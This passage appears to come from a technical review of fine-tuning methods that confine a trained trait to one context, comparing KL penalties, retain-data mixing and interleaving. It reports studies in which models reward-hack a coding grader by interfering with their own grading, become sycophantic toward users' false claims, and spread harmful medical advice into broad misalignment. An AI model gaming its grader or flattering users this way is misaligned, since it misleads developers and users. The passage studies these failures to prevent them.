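Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary retain data. They mixed code containing security holes with general chat requests answered by GPT-4.1, so the chat data was self-generated replay when GPT-4.1 was the model being fine-tuned. On the standard questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave at most 2.1% misaligned answers, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 31.2% at 20% insecure code and 43.3% at 90%. This system prompt did not appear in the training data and only resembled code.

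Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty, and one applied under the default prompt might do better than benign data. Still, a test of confinement should include prompts that share words, format or subject with the training data but call for the original behaviour, because benign data failed to preserve that behaviour on such prompts. The list of noir detectives and merchants has no prompts of this kind.

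## Reward hacking in reinforcement learning: two places to put the same KL penalty

Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it writes itself, so it can reinforce behaviour that no one put into the data. If the museum rewarded its chatbot for every laughing emoji a child sent back, the chatbot might learn to beg for emojis. Earning the reward without doing what the developer wanted is called reward hacking.

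According to Lambert, one reason for regularization is to keep the model from over-optimizing the reward, which is at best a proxy for the developer's real goal. The usual choice is a KL penalty on the same answers that earn the reward. Zhao and colleagues had confined goblins to one system prompt by penalizing changes under another, and they tried moving the penalty in the same way in reinforcement learning.

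### The ordinary penalty

With the training system prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$ written out, the loss that Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) give in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\text{tr}},x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid s_{\text{tr}},x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s_{\text{tr}},x)}\right].$$

The second term is a reverse KL penalty with weight $\beta$. It depends only on how much more likely an answer has become, so it penalizes improvements as well as reward hacks.

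Vassoyan and colleagues show that the penalty can hinder a desired change. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits with each step written out, then used reinforcement learning to extend it to eight. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model's earlier training led it to mishandle the extra digit. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right token at these points often fell back to its starting level. When they weakened the penalty wherever the original model was uncertain, the probability rose and stayed high, and the model learned the task much better.

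The penalty can also preserve hacking. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on single-digit multiplication with a grader that also accepted certain wrong answers. In one version, the grader accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. Training without a penalty cut the share of rewarded answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%, because the grader still rejected each of those answers on every other problem and the problems shared the same weights. A penalty with weight 0.3 returned the share to its original level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that KL is "not a free defense". But when the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, training with sampled answers raised the share by 66 percentage points, and staying near the original model would have been better.

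### A coding task with a loophole

The loophole in Zhao and colleagues' experiment also works on every problem. They took the task from *Steering RL Training* (2025), a post by ariaw, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda. Qwen3-4B solves medium and hard exercises from LeetCode, a website for programming practice, and a flaw in the grader lets a submitted program interfere with its own grading. A program that does this receives the same reward as a correct one. Before training, Qwen tried this in only 0.09% of answers. In every run that ariaw and colleagues observed without a countermeasure, hacking rose sharply after about 80 to 100 updates, and the trained models hacked 79% of the time.

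The training method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. Older methods train a second network, called a value model, to estimate how well the model should be doing. GRPO replaces it with a comparison inside a group of answers to the same prompt, as *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) notes. In its usual form, answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

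Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Zhao and colleagues sample 16 answers per problem, and give 3.0 for passing the grader and 0.5 for code that compiles. Suppose Qwen can't solve a problem, but one of its programs hacks the grader and the other 15 compile and fail. The hack then has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If no program had hacked the grader, all 16 would have earned the same reward and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

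So a hack has to turn up by chance before training can reinforce it. Each update uses 256 answers, so at a hack rate of 0.09%, about one update in five would include a hack. This is evidently enough for hacking to take over within a hundred updates.

### Moving the penalty to the default prompt

Zhao and colleagues train under a "Programmer" prompt, which tells the model that it is an expert Python programmer and asks for correct, efficient code. They compute the penalty on separate answers, which the current model writes with no system prompt. Writing $s_\emptyset$ for that default condition, the loss is

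$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{RL}}(\theta;s_{\text{tr}})+w\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_\emptyset,x)}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_\emptyset,x,y)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_\emptyset,x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The inner divergence compares the two models' next-token probabilities along the answer $y$. Like the ordinary penalty, it is a reverse KL to the frozen original model, but under a different system prompt. Training on the reward can now change answers under the Programmer prompt without directly increasing the penalty, which increases only when the default answers change too. This method takes more compute because the model has to generate a second set of answers.

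They chose reverse KL because it is sensitive to answers that the original model rarely gave. Plain GRPO raised the hacking rate without a system prompt to 41.8%. If we take 0.09% as the starting rate and sort answers only by whether they hack, reverse KL is 2.25 nats and forward KL is 0.53. By the same method, raising the share of correct programs from 43% to 45% adds less than 0.001 nats of reverse KL, because the original model already wrote correct programs often. The actual KL from becoming more accurate is higher, since the gains fall unevenly across problems. Reverse KL can therefore penalize a new hack far more than an improvement at something the model could already do. This is also true of the ordinary penalty, so it gives no reason to prefer either placement.

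### Accuracy and hacking under four prompts

The comparison includes inoculation prompting, in which a system prompt invites the unwanted behaviour during training and the developer removes it afterwards. Both KL penalties have weight 0.05. Zhao and colleagues tested every model under the Programmer prompt, with no system prompt, as "a helpful assistant", and under an "Anti-hack" prompt that forbids reward hacking. The loophole was open in all four cases. Accuracy on held-out problems, in per cent with standard deviations across training runs, was:

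| Training | Programmer | No system prompt | Helpful | Anti-hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.0 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 39.3 |
| Plain GRPO | 45.4 ± 6.3 | 43.3 ± 2.4 | 43.3 ± 5.2 | 44.0 ± 5.5 |
| Ordinary KL | 40.7 ± 1.8 | 42.0 ± 2.4 | 38.9 ± 2.1 | 39.6 ± 2.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 ± 3.7 | 40.0 ± 0.7 | 39.6 ± 5.6 | 37.8 ± 3.0 |
| KL under default prompt | 44.2 ± 3.8 | 45.1 ± 1.5 | 42.7 ± 1.2 | 44.9 ± 3.4 |

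The percentage of answers that hacked the grader was:

| Training | Programmer | No system prompt | Helpful | Anti-hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain GRPO | 49.8 ± 7.8 | 41.8 ± 6.2 | 54.7 ± 7.2 | 53.6 ± 8.7 |
| Ordinary KL | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7 ± 10.4 | 23.3 ± 17.4 | 45.1 ± 11.5 | 39.1 ± 14.8 |
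| KL under default prompt | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

Plain GRPO produced slightly more hacking under the prompt that forbids it than under the training prompt. Inoculation prompting did poorly on both measures, and ariaw and colleagues had also found that its protection on this task was only modest and very variable.

Zhao and colleagues correctly report in their abstract that their default-prompt penalty cut hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2%. But the ordinary penalty cut it to zero, so the argument for moving the penalty rests on accuracy. Averaged over the four prompts, accuracy rose above the base model's by 4.5 points with plain GRPO, 4.8 with the default-prompt penalty and 0.8 with the ordinary penalty.

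### How good the accuracy evidence is

The default-prompt penalty beats the ordinary one by 3.5, 3.1, 3.8 and 5.3 points under the four prompts. On the 150-problem test set, each gap is five to eight problems. The one-standard-deviation ranges around the two means overlap under every prompt except Helpful.

Zhao and colleagues report using three training runs per setting when they varied the weight of their penalty. The main results also seem to rest on three runs, because one hacked answer among 450 (three runs on 150 problems) would give exactly the reported 0.2 ± 0.4. If each method had three runs, a t-test on the reported means and standard deviations finds no significant accuracy difference at the 5% level under any of the four prompts, though Helpful comes close. All four differences are in the same direction, but they come from the same few models, so they aren't independent evidence.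 The accuracy advantage is plausible, but it could disappear with a few more runs.

Even with more runs, the comparison might be uneven, because a weight of 0.05 may not restrain training as strongly under the default prompt as it does on the rewarded answers. Zhao and colleagues tried their own penalty at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1. Hacking stayed at or below 0.7% at every weight, except for some under a prompt that explained the loophole and invited its use, while larger weights mostly reduced accuracy. They report only one weight for the ordinary penalty. If the ordinary penalty also stopped hacking at 0.01 and restricted learning less, most of the gap might close. The Programmer prompt is not very different from having no prompt, so their penalty could be acting as a weaker version of the ordinary one.

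Three runs are also a small sample for judging whether hacking will appear at all. Ariaw and colleagues found that most runs with countermeasures either stayed clean or reached 40–60% hacking, and they warn that a single run would often have misled them. If a method failed in a third of runs on average, three runs would still all be clean about 30% of the time. The evidence for the default-prompt penalty is stronger because the runs at other weights also stayed almost clean.

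A developer who knows about a loophole can penalize the hacks directly. With a perfect detector, ariaw and colleagues reduced hacking to about zero and got higher accuracy than they did by training without the loophole. When they made the detector wrong 10% of the time, one run started hacking despite the penalty, and hacking averaged 15%. A KL penalty needs no detector, and Zhao and colleagues propose theirs for exploits that nobody has noticed yet.

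### Why hacking vanished under the training prompt

In the supervised experiments, the same approach removed the trained behaviour except under the training prompt. In reinforcement learning, the hacking also disappeared under the Programmer prompt, where the new penalty doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the results differ because demonstrations teach the behaviour directly, whereas a reward can reinforce only what the model happens to try. A penalty that discourages hacking across contexts therefore leaves fewer hacks to reinforce.

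The size of the rewards suggests that the ordinary penalty also works by preventing discovery. Li and colleagues show that at the exact optimum of the ordinary objective, equally rewarded answers to a problem keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model. At Qwen's average rates, correct programs would still outnumber hacks by about 420 to 1 on problems it can solve. On a problem it can never solve, the only rewarded answers are hacks. A model that always hacked such a problem would gain 3.0 in reward, but it would have to diverge by at least $\ln(1/0.0009)\approx 7.0$ nats, which adds a penalty of 0.35 at a weight of 0.05. GRPO rescales rewards, so this comparison is only rough, but the gain from hacking should still exceed the penalty. The best policy would solve what it can and hack the rest. Since the models trained with the ordinary penalty never hacked, 200 updates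 probably did not take them to that optimum.

A longer run might therefore still end in hacking under either penalty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports a similar result with a different reward, the model's certainty about its own answers. Without a penalty, accuracy on a coding benchmark fell to 9.3% by step 200. With an ordinary KL penalty at a weight of 0.005, accuracy peaked at 15.0% and fell to 13.0% by step 80. The penalty slowed the decline but did not fully prevent it, although its weight was a tenth of the one Zhao and colleagues used.

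One way to test their hypothesis would be to add the default-prompt penalty only after a model has learned to hack under the Programmer prompt. Training would then have many hacks to reinforce, so the hacking should persist under that prompt but disappear under others. Training under a persona far from the default, such as the homunculus, should also weaken the penalty's protection, because less of what the model learns would appear in its default answers.

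Unwanted traits that are already common would be harder for either penalty to limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* pairs the coding task with medical conversations in which the reward partly favours sycophancy. Suppose a chat model already agrees with a fifth of its users' false claims and training raises this to three fifths. Reverse KL is then only 0.38 nats, about a sixth of the figure for the spread of hacking, although the rate has risen by almost as many percentage points. The model also would not need to discover the behaviour by chance, since every group of 16 answers would probably contain some that agree.

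## Harmful medical advice and learned agreement: small retain sets compared

A system prompt can explicitly mark when a new trait applies. Often there is no such marker, because the developer wants the trait on one subject regardless of the system prompt. The retain prompts must then come from other subjects, and there are too many to cover them all. Azarbal and colleagues tested how far a small retain set can protect behaviour that it doesn't cover. Their set was less than a quarter of the size of the training data and left out many of the situations in which spillover appears.

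Azarbal and colleagues published the work on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in July 2025. It doesn't seem to have become a paper since. Most of the results appear only as points on plots, without printed values, so it is easier to tell which method did better than by how much. One axis of each plot shows how well the model learned the task, and the other shows how well it stayed aligned elsewhere. Varying a method's strength traces out a curve, and one method beats another if it keeps more alignment at the same task performance.

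### Three losses for one retain set

Write $T$ for the task data, $A$ for the retain data and $L_{\text{CE}}$ for the ordinary supervised loss. Plain mixing pools the two sets:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(T\cup A).$$

Every example counts equally, so a small retain set has little influence. If the task data had 7,000 examples, 300 retain examples would make up about 4% of the mix. Up-weighted mixing gives the retain data its own term:

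$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(T)+\lambda\,L_{\text{CE}}(A).$$

If each term is an average over its set, then at $\lambda=1$ one retain example counts as much as 23 task examples. The KL penalty replaces the loss on the stored answers with a comparison between the two models:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}(T)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

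The trained model comes first, so as written this is a reverse KL.

With a small retain set, lowering the ordinary loss can raise the penalty, even on the retain prompts. Suppose that a stored answer begins "Thank you" and that the original model begins its answer that way 20% of the time. The ordinary loss on this opening falls from $-\ln 0.2\approx 1.61$ nats to 0.01 nats as the model's probability of producing it rises to 99%. Reverse KL, if we count all other openings as one alternative, meanwhile rises from 0 to about 1.54 nats. A model that sees the same few hundred answers repeatedly can therefore lower its loss by memorising them, which moves it away from the original behaviour. A larger $\lambda$ strengthens this effect.

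Azarbal and colleagues count mixing, with or without the extra weight, as one method and the KL penalty as another. They also tested five more:

- A *representation constraint* penalizes the mean squared difference between the two models' internal activations on the retain data, at every hidden layer.
- *Gradient projection* takes the task gradient $g_T$ and removes the part that lies along the retain gradient $g_A$, leaving $g_T-\frac{g_T\cdot g_A}{\|g_A\|^2}\,g_A$. A small step in the remaining direction doesn't change the retain loss, at least to first order.
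- *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of answers. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, taking the original model's probabilities as the starting point.
- *Safe LoRA* projects the adapter's weight changes onto a subspace derived from the difference between an aligned model and its base model. A developer can apply it after training has finished.
- *O-LoRA* trains one adapter on the retain data and another on the task, and penalizes overlap between the two.

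### Bad medical advice in Qwen3-8B

In the first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model that Alibaba released in April 2025, on harmful medical advice. The target trait was giving bad advice on medical questions, and they wanted the model to stay aligned on everything else. No developer would want this model, but developers may want to confine other traits to one context. The researchers give the example of a model that manages workers, which might benefit from being modestly power-seeking in that role but would be dangerous if it were power-seeking everywhere.

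In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), incorrect advice on law, car maintenance, mathematics and other subjects produced about as much broad misalignment as incorrect health advice did.

The retain set was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answers. Azarbal and colleagues measured uptake with eight rephrased medical questions, which is a small sample, and spillover with the general questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer from 0 to 100. The original Qwen model never scored below 80, so they counted every answer below 80 as misaligned. This threshold is much stricter than the one in the original work, which counts only answers below 30, so an answer that is merely careless could count as misaligned here.

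Mixing in the HHH examples made the model slightly less aligned on general questions. Giving the examples more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less of the bad medical advice. The KL penalty and DPO best combined general alignment with learning the bad advice, while Safe LoRA did worse than the other methods in the plot. The plot omits O-LoRA because it performed so poorly. Results varied little from run to run, so the ranking in this experiment is probably not due to the random seed.

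They also cite an independent finding on the same medical data that a KL penalty confines the bad advice better than mixing does. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) describes a similar result by Soligo and colleagues, whose models learned the narrow version of the behaviour only with an added KL penalty. Azarbal and colleagues note that longer training with the penalty improved the trade-off further. This would make sense if, as Soligo and colleagues argue, narrow misalignment is harder to learn than general misalignment.

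Mixing also failed to prevent misalignment with far more than 300 retain examples. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 rows of bad medical advice and an equal number of rows from UltraChat, a large public set of ordinary chat conversations. On 56 general questions, an average of 28.5% of coherent answers over three runs were misaligned by the 30-point standard, though the rate may have been higher without the chat data.

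### Why the penalty beat mixing

A forum commenter was surprised by the gap. The commenter argued that the two methods should have behaved similarly if the model had written the retained answers, since replay amounts to a forward KL penalty. One of the authors replied that the model had not written the HHH answers, so training on them taught it the patterns of that dataset, whereas the KL penalty on the same data kept it close to its earlier behaviour.

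Another explanation in the same reply is that some of the preferred answers in the HHH set are not very good. HHH is a preference dataset, in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer, and some of the better answers are aligned only by comparison with the worse ones. Ordinary training teaches the model to copy them anyway. If the original Qwen would have scored at least 80 on the prompt and the stored answer deserves 60, copying it makes the model worse. This would explain how "helpful, honest and harmless" data could reduce alignment.

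DPO and the KL penalty did best, which fits this second explanation because a poor "better" answer should harm them least. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so it can use a pair in which both are mediocre. The KL penalty never trains the model to copy the answers, so it doesn't need good ones either.

The experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from who wrote the answers and how much from their quality. One author said it would be valuable to repeat the experiment with answers sampled from the original Qwen. If mixing then did as well as the penalty, both explanations would still be possible, since the original Qwen's answers are also better. A cleaner test would add a third set of answers, written by another model but scoring as high as Qwen's.

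Azarbal and colleagues also tried mixing in a different retain set, a safety dataset by Levy and colleagues, and it protected general alignment better than the HHH data. They describe it as more diverse, and the HHH set had only 221 distinct examples. But the two sets also differ in subject and answer quality, so the comparison shows that the choice of retain data matters, but not which property made the difference.

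### A model that learned to agree

In the second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a two-billion-parameter Gemma model a harmless skill, finding greatest common divisors. (They call the model both Gemma-2b-it, released in February 2024, and gemma-2-2b-it, its July 2024 successor.) Some of the training prompts only ask for the divisor. In the others, as in Zhao and colleagues' sycophancy data, the user proposes an answer that is always correct. The data therefore contain no sycophancy, since the assistant agrees only with users who are right, but they also contain no examples of it disagreeing.

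*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reuses this set-up and prints one of the training examples. A user studying number theory asks whether the greatest common divisor of 192 and 160 is 32. The assistant opens with "Excellent work!" and then confirms the answer with Euclid's algorithm. Dividing 192 by 160 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 160 by 32 leaves none. A model can learn to write that opening without checking anything, because "agree" and "agree if the calculation works out" produce the same words on every training example.

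Fine-tuning made the model better at divisors and at finding remainders. Euclid's algorithm uses remainders at every step, although the term never appears in the training data. The model also became more sycophantic about divisors, other mathematics, capital cities and medical advice, with a larger effect in mathematics than in the other subjects. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, Azarbal and colleagues counted only questions that the model answered correctly when asked directly. For example, the model was sycophantic if it knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia but still confirmed that the capital was Sydney.

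They trained the model to write the user's messages as well as the assistant's, and the users in the training data were never wrong. Training on the user's messages may have contributed to the sycophancy, but it wasn't necessary, since Wichers and colleagues trained only on the assistant's answers, with 1,000 examples, and their model also became sycophantic.

The retain set consisted of conversations in which a user names the wrong capital city and the assistant corrects the mistake. Gradient projection gave the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to sycophancy, and the KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. Safe LoRA again did poorly. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that the difference between an aligned model and its base model captures traits such as refusing harmful requests, but that post-training may also have made the model more sycophantic.

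This ranking is much less certain than the one for medical advice. Each method had six training runs, and the 95% confidence intervals were wide even for training on the mathematics alone, so one run might produce far more sycophancy than another with the same method. However, the comparison did not depend on a single setting. The account gradientrouting-spar released checkpoints, apparently from this experiment, whose names indicate weights on the retain loss from 0.1 to 10.

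Whatever its weight, a KL penalty can only hold the model to what it did before. If the original Gemma confirmed one wrong capital in five, a perfect penalty would preserve that rate. Mixing in corrections could lower it, because the stored answers always correct the user. When the original model already has a trait to some extent, training on answers that the original model didn't write can therefore be an advantage, provided those answers are good.

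### Which retain data protected which questions

Azarbal and colleagues varied the subject of the retain data and found that examples about divisors reduced sycophancy on divisor questions, while examples from more distant subjects did not. They conclude that a narrow retain set may mainly protect subjects related to it in meaning, but they call their evidence for this anecdotal.

A model can fit both sets of data perfectly by using the subject as a cue, correcting mistakes about capitals and confirming every claim about divisors. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on recipes similarly learned to misbehave when fish came up. Azarbal and colleagues describe such results as overfitting, or as a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimize for it. The loss on the retain set falls while the behaviour it was supposed to measure gets worse.

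But closeness in meaning cannot be the whole explanation. The training data already contained plain divisor questions with no proposed answer, which are as close to the test questions as any retain data could be, and the model became sycophantic anyway. Corrections of wrong divisors also contradict the rule "always agree" on the subject where the model was learning it, so the model has to check the numbers to fit the data. A developer who can write such corrections already knows the dataset's flaw and is repairing it, which is easier than guarding against a flaw that nobody has noticed.

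Epifano offers some measurements of what contradicting examples do, again for bad medical advice. The purpose there was to remove the misalignment, so a loss of the bad advice was welcome. Each figure for a changed dataset comes from three training runs unless the table notes otherwise:

| Change to the 1:1 mix of bad medical advice and chat | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
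| Delete a quarter of the bad advice | 26.8% |
| Delete it and add correct answers to as many new medical questions | 23.1% (first three of six runs) |
| Replace it with correct answers to the same questions | 19.5% |

Correcting 1,712 bad answers reduced misalignment by 9 points, while deleting them reduced it by less than 2. Adding correct answers to new medical questions had an effect between these two. Over all six runs, adding them gave a misalignment rate 3.8 points lower than deletion alone.

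A small amount of correct medical advice also repaired an already misaligned model better than the same amount of ordinary chat. After equal further training, the model trained on corrections gave misaligned answers to general questions 12.5 points less often than the one trained on chat (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.2). It made almost no difference whether the corrections answered the original medical questions or other ones.

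These gains come with a weaker target trait, which is a drawback for someone who wants to keep it. On held-out medical questions, replacing a quarter of the bad advice raised the quality of the answers by 17.3 points out of 100. Adding correct answers to new questions raised it by about 6 points compared with deletion. If the developer wanted the model to give bad medical advice, as Azarbal and colleagues do, these increases would mean it had learned the trait less well. Examples that contradict the trait on its own subject are good at stopping it from spreading partly because they weaken it on that subject.

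Comparisons like these also depend on surface features of the data. Earlier work found that a few aligned examples could quickly realign a misaligned model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports the same effect but finds that differences in answer length largely explain it. With lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Epifano matched the amount of answer text between corrections and chat, so length probably doesn't explain the 12.5 points. The HHH answers came from a different source than the medical advice, and if they also differed in length, Qwen could easily have distinguished the two sets that way.

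One part of an apparently single trait can also remain after another part disappears. When Wichers and colleagues added instructions to praise the user to the training prompts, the trained model gave less praise to users who were wrong, but most of these instructions did not make it agree with those users less often. Flattery and agreement are evidently separate behaviors, even though every training example contains both. Retained conversations with a sober tone might therefore stop the model from complimenting users but not from confirming their false claims.

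### Coloured points and trigger words

Azarbal and colleagues built a toy problem to study the effect of distance in a more controlled setting. The model is given a point in a square and a trigger word, and has to name a colour. The trigger comes from one of seven categories with 15 strings each: objects, animals, foods, actions, positive emotions, negative emotions, and random strings such as "kf4w6ec". Depending on where the point lies, the right answer is orange or green for the six categories of real words, and green or blue for random strings.

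They first taught Gemma this rule with 12 triggers from each category and 20 points per trigger. The model then named the right colour every time, including for new points and unseen triggers. It stands in for the original aligned model.

Then they changed the rule for one category. They fine-tuned the model on nine words for positive emotions, again with 20 points each. The new colours were blue in the upper half of the square and orange in the lower half. The model learned them, but its accuracy on every other category fell from 100% to zero.

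Zero accuracy means that the model's answers were consistently wrong, as they would be if it applied the new colours to everything. Azarbal and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, but a model that had forgotten the rule and guessed among three colours would still be right about a third of the time. The museum's chatbot also applies what it learned too broadly when it answers a refund request with a pun. It can still write a polite letter, but it hasn't learned when not to be playful.

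The first remedy added 20 retain examples to 180 task examples, so they made up 10% of the mix. All 20 used a single trigger from another category, such as "pizza", with its original colours. The model then gave the right colours for "pizza" and kept the new ones for positive emotions, but it still failed on other foods and on the remaining categories. Random strings were the exception, because retaining one string restored much of the accuracy on unseen triggers.

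Five triggers from one category gave wider protection, raising accuracy for other words in that category. When the retained words were objects, foods, actions or animals, accuracy also rose in categories with no retain data. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect. Even with five triggers, accuracy in that category improved slowly, and it rarely improved in others.

The categories hard to protect were thus the ones closest to the change. "Sad" and "happy" appear in similar sentences, and a model that has learned new colours for "happy" needs many examples before it treats "sad" differently. If the museum's chatbot behaves the same way, refund letters should be fairly easy to keep serious, and the developer should use most of the retain data for messages that resemble the children's questions, such as messages from parents planning a school visit.

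Two details of the toy problem complicate this reading. Random strings had their own colours from the start, so the model may have separated them easily because their answers were different, not only because they don't look like words. Also, five triggers came with 100 examples while one trigger came with 20, so the wider protection could come from the extra examples as well as the variety of words. A run with 100 examples for "pizza" alone would show which matters.

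The toy problem also shows that the authorship of the answers is at most a partial explanation. The model already gave the retained colours with perfect accuracy, so it had in effect written the retained answers itself, yet it still overfitted to the single trigger. A forward KL penalty on those 20 examples would have imposed nearly the same constraint and would probably have failed too. Even with self-generated replay, the developer has to choose a wide enough range of prompts. Kaczér and colleagues choose examples using the perplexity gap, which compares how well an aligned and a misaligned model predict each candidate.

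## A KL penalty on the training text against 5% interleaved data

A company that sells fine-tuning doesn't know in advance what each customer will teach its models and can't write new retain data for every customer, so it needs a safeguard that works on any dataset. Kaczér and colleagues compared several candidates, including a KL penalty on the customer's own training text and interleaving, which spreads a small amount of general retain data evenly through the customer's examples. In the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, the penalty prevented most of the spillover, but the model also lost much of the trait. Well-chosen interleaved data prevented about as much spillover in the smaller of their two models and left the trait almost intact.

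### Four harmful datasets and one judge

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of two open chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on each of four datasets. One contains the coding answers with hidden security holes that led to the discovery of emergent misalignment. The other three, by Chua and colleagues, contain harmful advice on law, medicine and security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote innocent questions in each field and answered them both correctly and harmfully. Chua and colleagues kept only harmful answers that were subtle and that two other language models classified as dangerous. Each dataset has 6,000 harmful examples, and Kaczér and colleagues trained on 5,400 of them.

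As in the experiment with Qwen3-8B, the harmful answers stand in for any new behaviour that a customer wants on one subject. They are useful for testing because they spread readily to other subjects. A good safeguard in this test lets the model answer harmfully on the training subject but not on others.

Kaczér and colleagues measured spillover with 24 open-ended general questions from the original work on emergent misalignment, and uptake with 30 held-out questions from each dataset. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each answer's alignment and coherence separately from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. An answer that scores below 50 for coherence counts as incoherent rather than misaligned, however harmful it is.

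Kaczér and colleagues used a smaller judge than the original work's GPT-4o to save money, and they don't expect this to introduce much bias. A judge that is a little too strict or too lenient would affect the scores of all the safeguards alike, so the ranking is probably unaffected. Each result also comes from a single training run, which is a more serious limitation. Two versions of the paper give different numbers for some of the same settings, which gives a rough idea of the noise. With the KL penalty on legal advice, the 7B model's general misalignment was 2.2% in one version and 3.0% in the other. With 5% interleaved data on medical advice, the 32B model's was 7.1% in one and 11.3% in the other.

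### A penalty on the harmful answers themselves

The loss with the penalty is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{CE}}(\theta)+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0),$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original model and $L_{\text{CE}}$ for the ordinary supervised loss. Kaczér and colleagues compute both terms on the same text, the customer's questions and answers, whereas Azarbal and colleagues measured their penalty on separate alignment prompts.

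Suppose a training answer contains advice for a patient to double a dose. At the word "double", the supervised loss pushes the probability up, and the penalty pushes it down because the original model would rarely have used that word there. The two terms therefore conflict at the words that express the trait. On a general question, such as what to do when bored, the penalty has no direct effect. It can reduce spillover to such questions only by limiting how far the weights move or by leading training to a different solution.

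Kaczér and colleagues don't say whether they use forward or reverse KL. The order of the arguments in $D_{\text{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$, with the trained model first, suggests reverse KL, but the notation is ambiguous. The direction matters less here than in reinforcement learning, because both models process the same stored answers and the direction only determines which model's next-token probabilities weight the comparison at each token. The formula also doesn't specify whether the code sums or averages the divergence over the tokens of an answer.

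### Interleaving, and how to choose the examples

Kaczér and colleagues used the benign part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic dataset built for safety moderation, as retain data. This part contains harmless requests on many subjects with helpful answers. They added between 1 and 50 of these examples for every 100 harmful ones and trained on everything with the ordinary loss. At 5%, this means 270 benign examples spread among 5,400 harmful ones.

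Kaczér and colleagues chose general examples because a provider can add the same set to every customer's data. Correct answers on the customer's own subject would have to be written anew for each dataset, and for many datasets it isn't clear what a "correct" version would be. Such answers also don't always prevent misalignment. By their account, OpenAI's work on persona features found that 10% correct data was enough to considerably reduce emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, but that models became misaligned even when half of their medical examples were correct.

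Some retain examples should protect more than others. A model has little reason to avoid a generally harmful persona if that persona predicts the retained answers almost as well as the original model does. Kaczér and colleagues therefore score each candidate by its perplexity gap. They first train some misaligned models, and then compare how well these models and the aligned model predict the candidate's answer. For a prompt $x$ with answer $y$, let

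$$\ell_m(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\log\pi_m(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

be model $m$'s average loss per token. With one misaligned model, the gap is

$$g(x,y)=\ell_{\text{misaligned}}(x,y)-\ell_{\text{aligned}}(x,y).$$

Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so $g$ is the log of the ratio of the two perplexities. With several misaligned models, one can average their losses. Training then uses the candidates with the largest gaps.

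The museum could use the same method. It would first fine-tune its chatbot on the playful answers with no safeguard, which produces a model that jokes everywhere. Then it would measure the loss of both this model and the original on old correspondence. If a reply about opening hours has a loss of 0.50 nats per token under the original and 0.55 under the joking model, the gap is only 0.05, and training on the reply would teach the model little about when to be serious. A refund letter with losses of 0.8 and 1.4 has a gap of 0.6 and is a much better retain example. The museum wouldn't have to guess where the jokes do the most damage, but it would still have to collect the right kind of letters.

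Choosing retain data by gap alone may select many refusals, which are poor examples of how to answer an ordinary question. Refusals may have large gaps because a sentence such as "I can't help with that" is fairly predictable to an aligned model but not to one trained to give harmful advice. Kaczér and colleagues tested selection with and without a filter that removes refusals, and they call the filtered version Interleaving++. They also tried replacing the WildGuardMix answers with answers from the original Qwen model, which makes the retain data self-generated replay.

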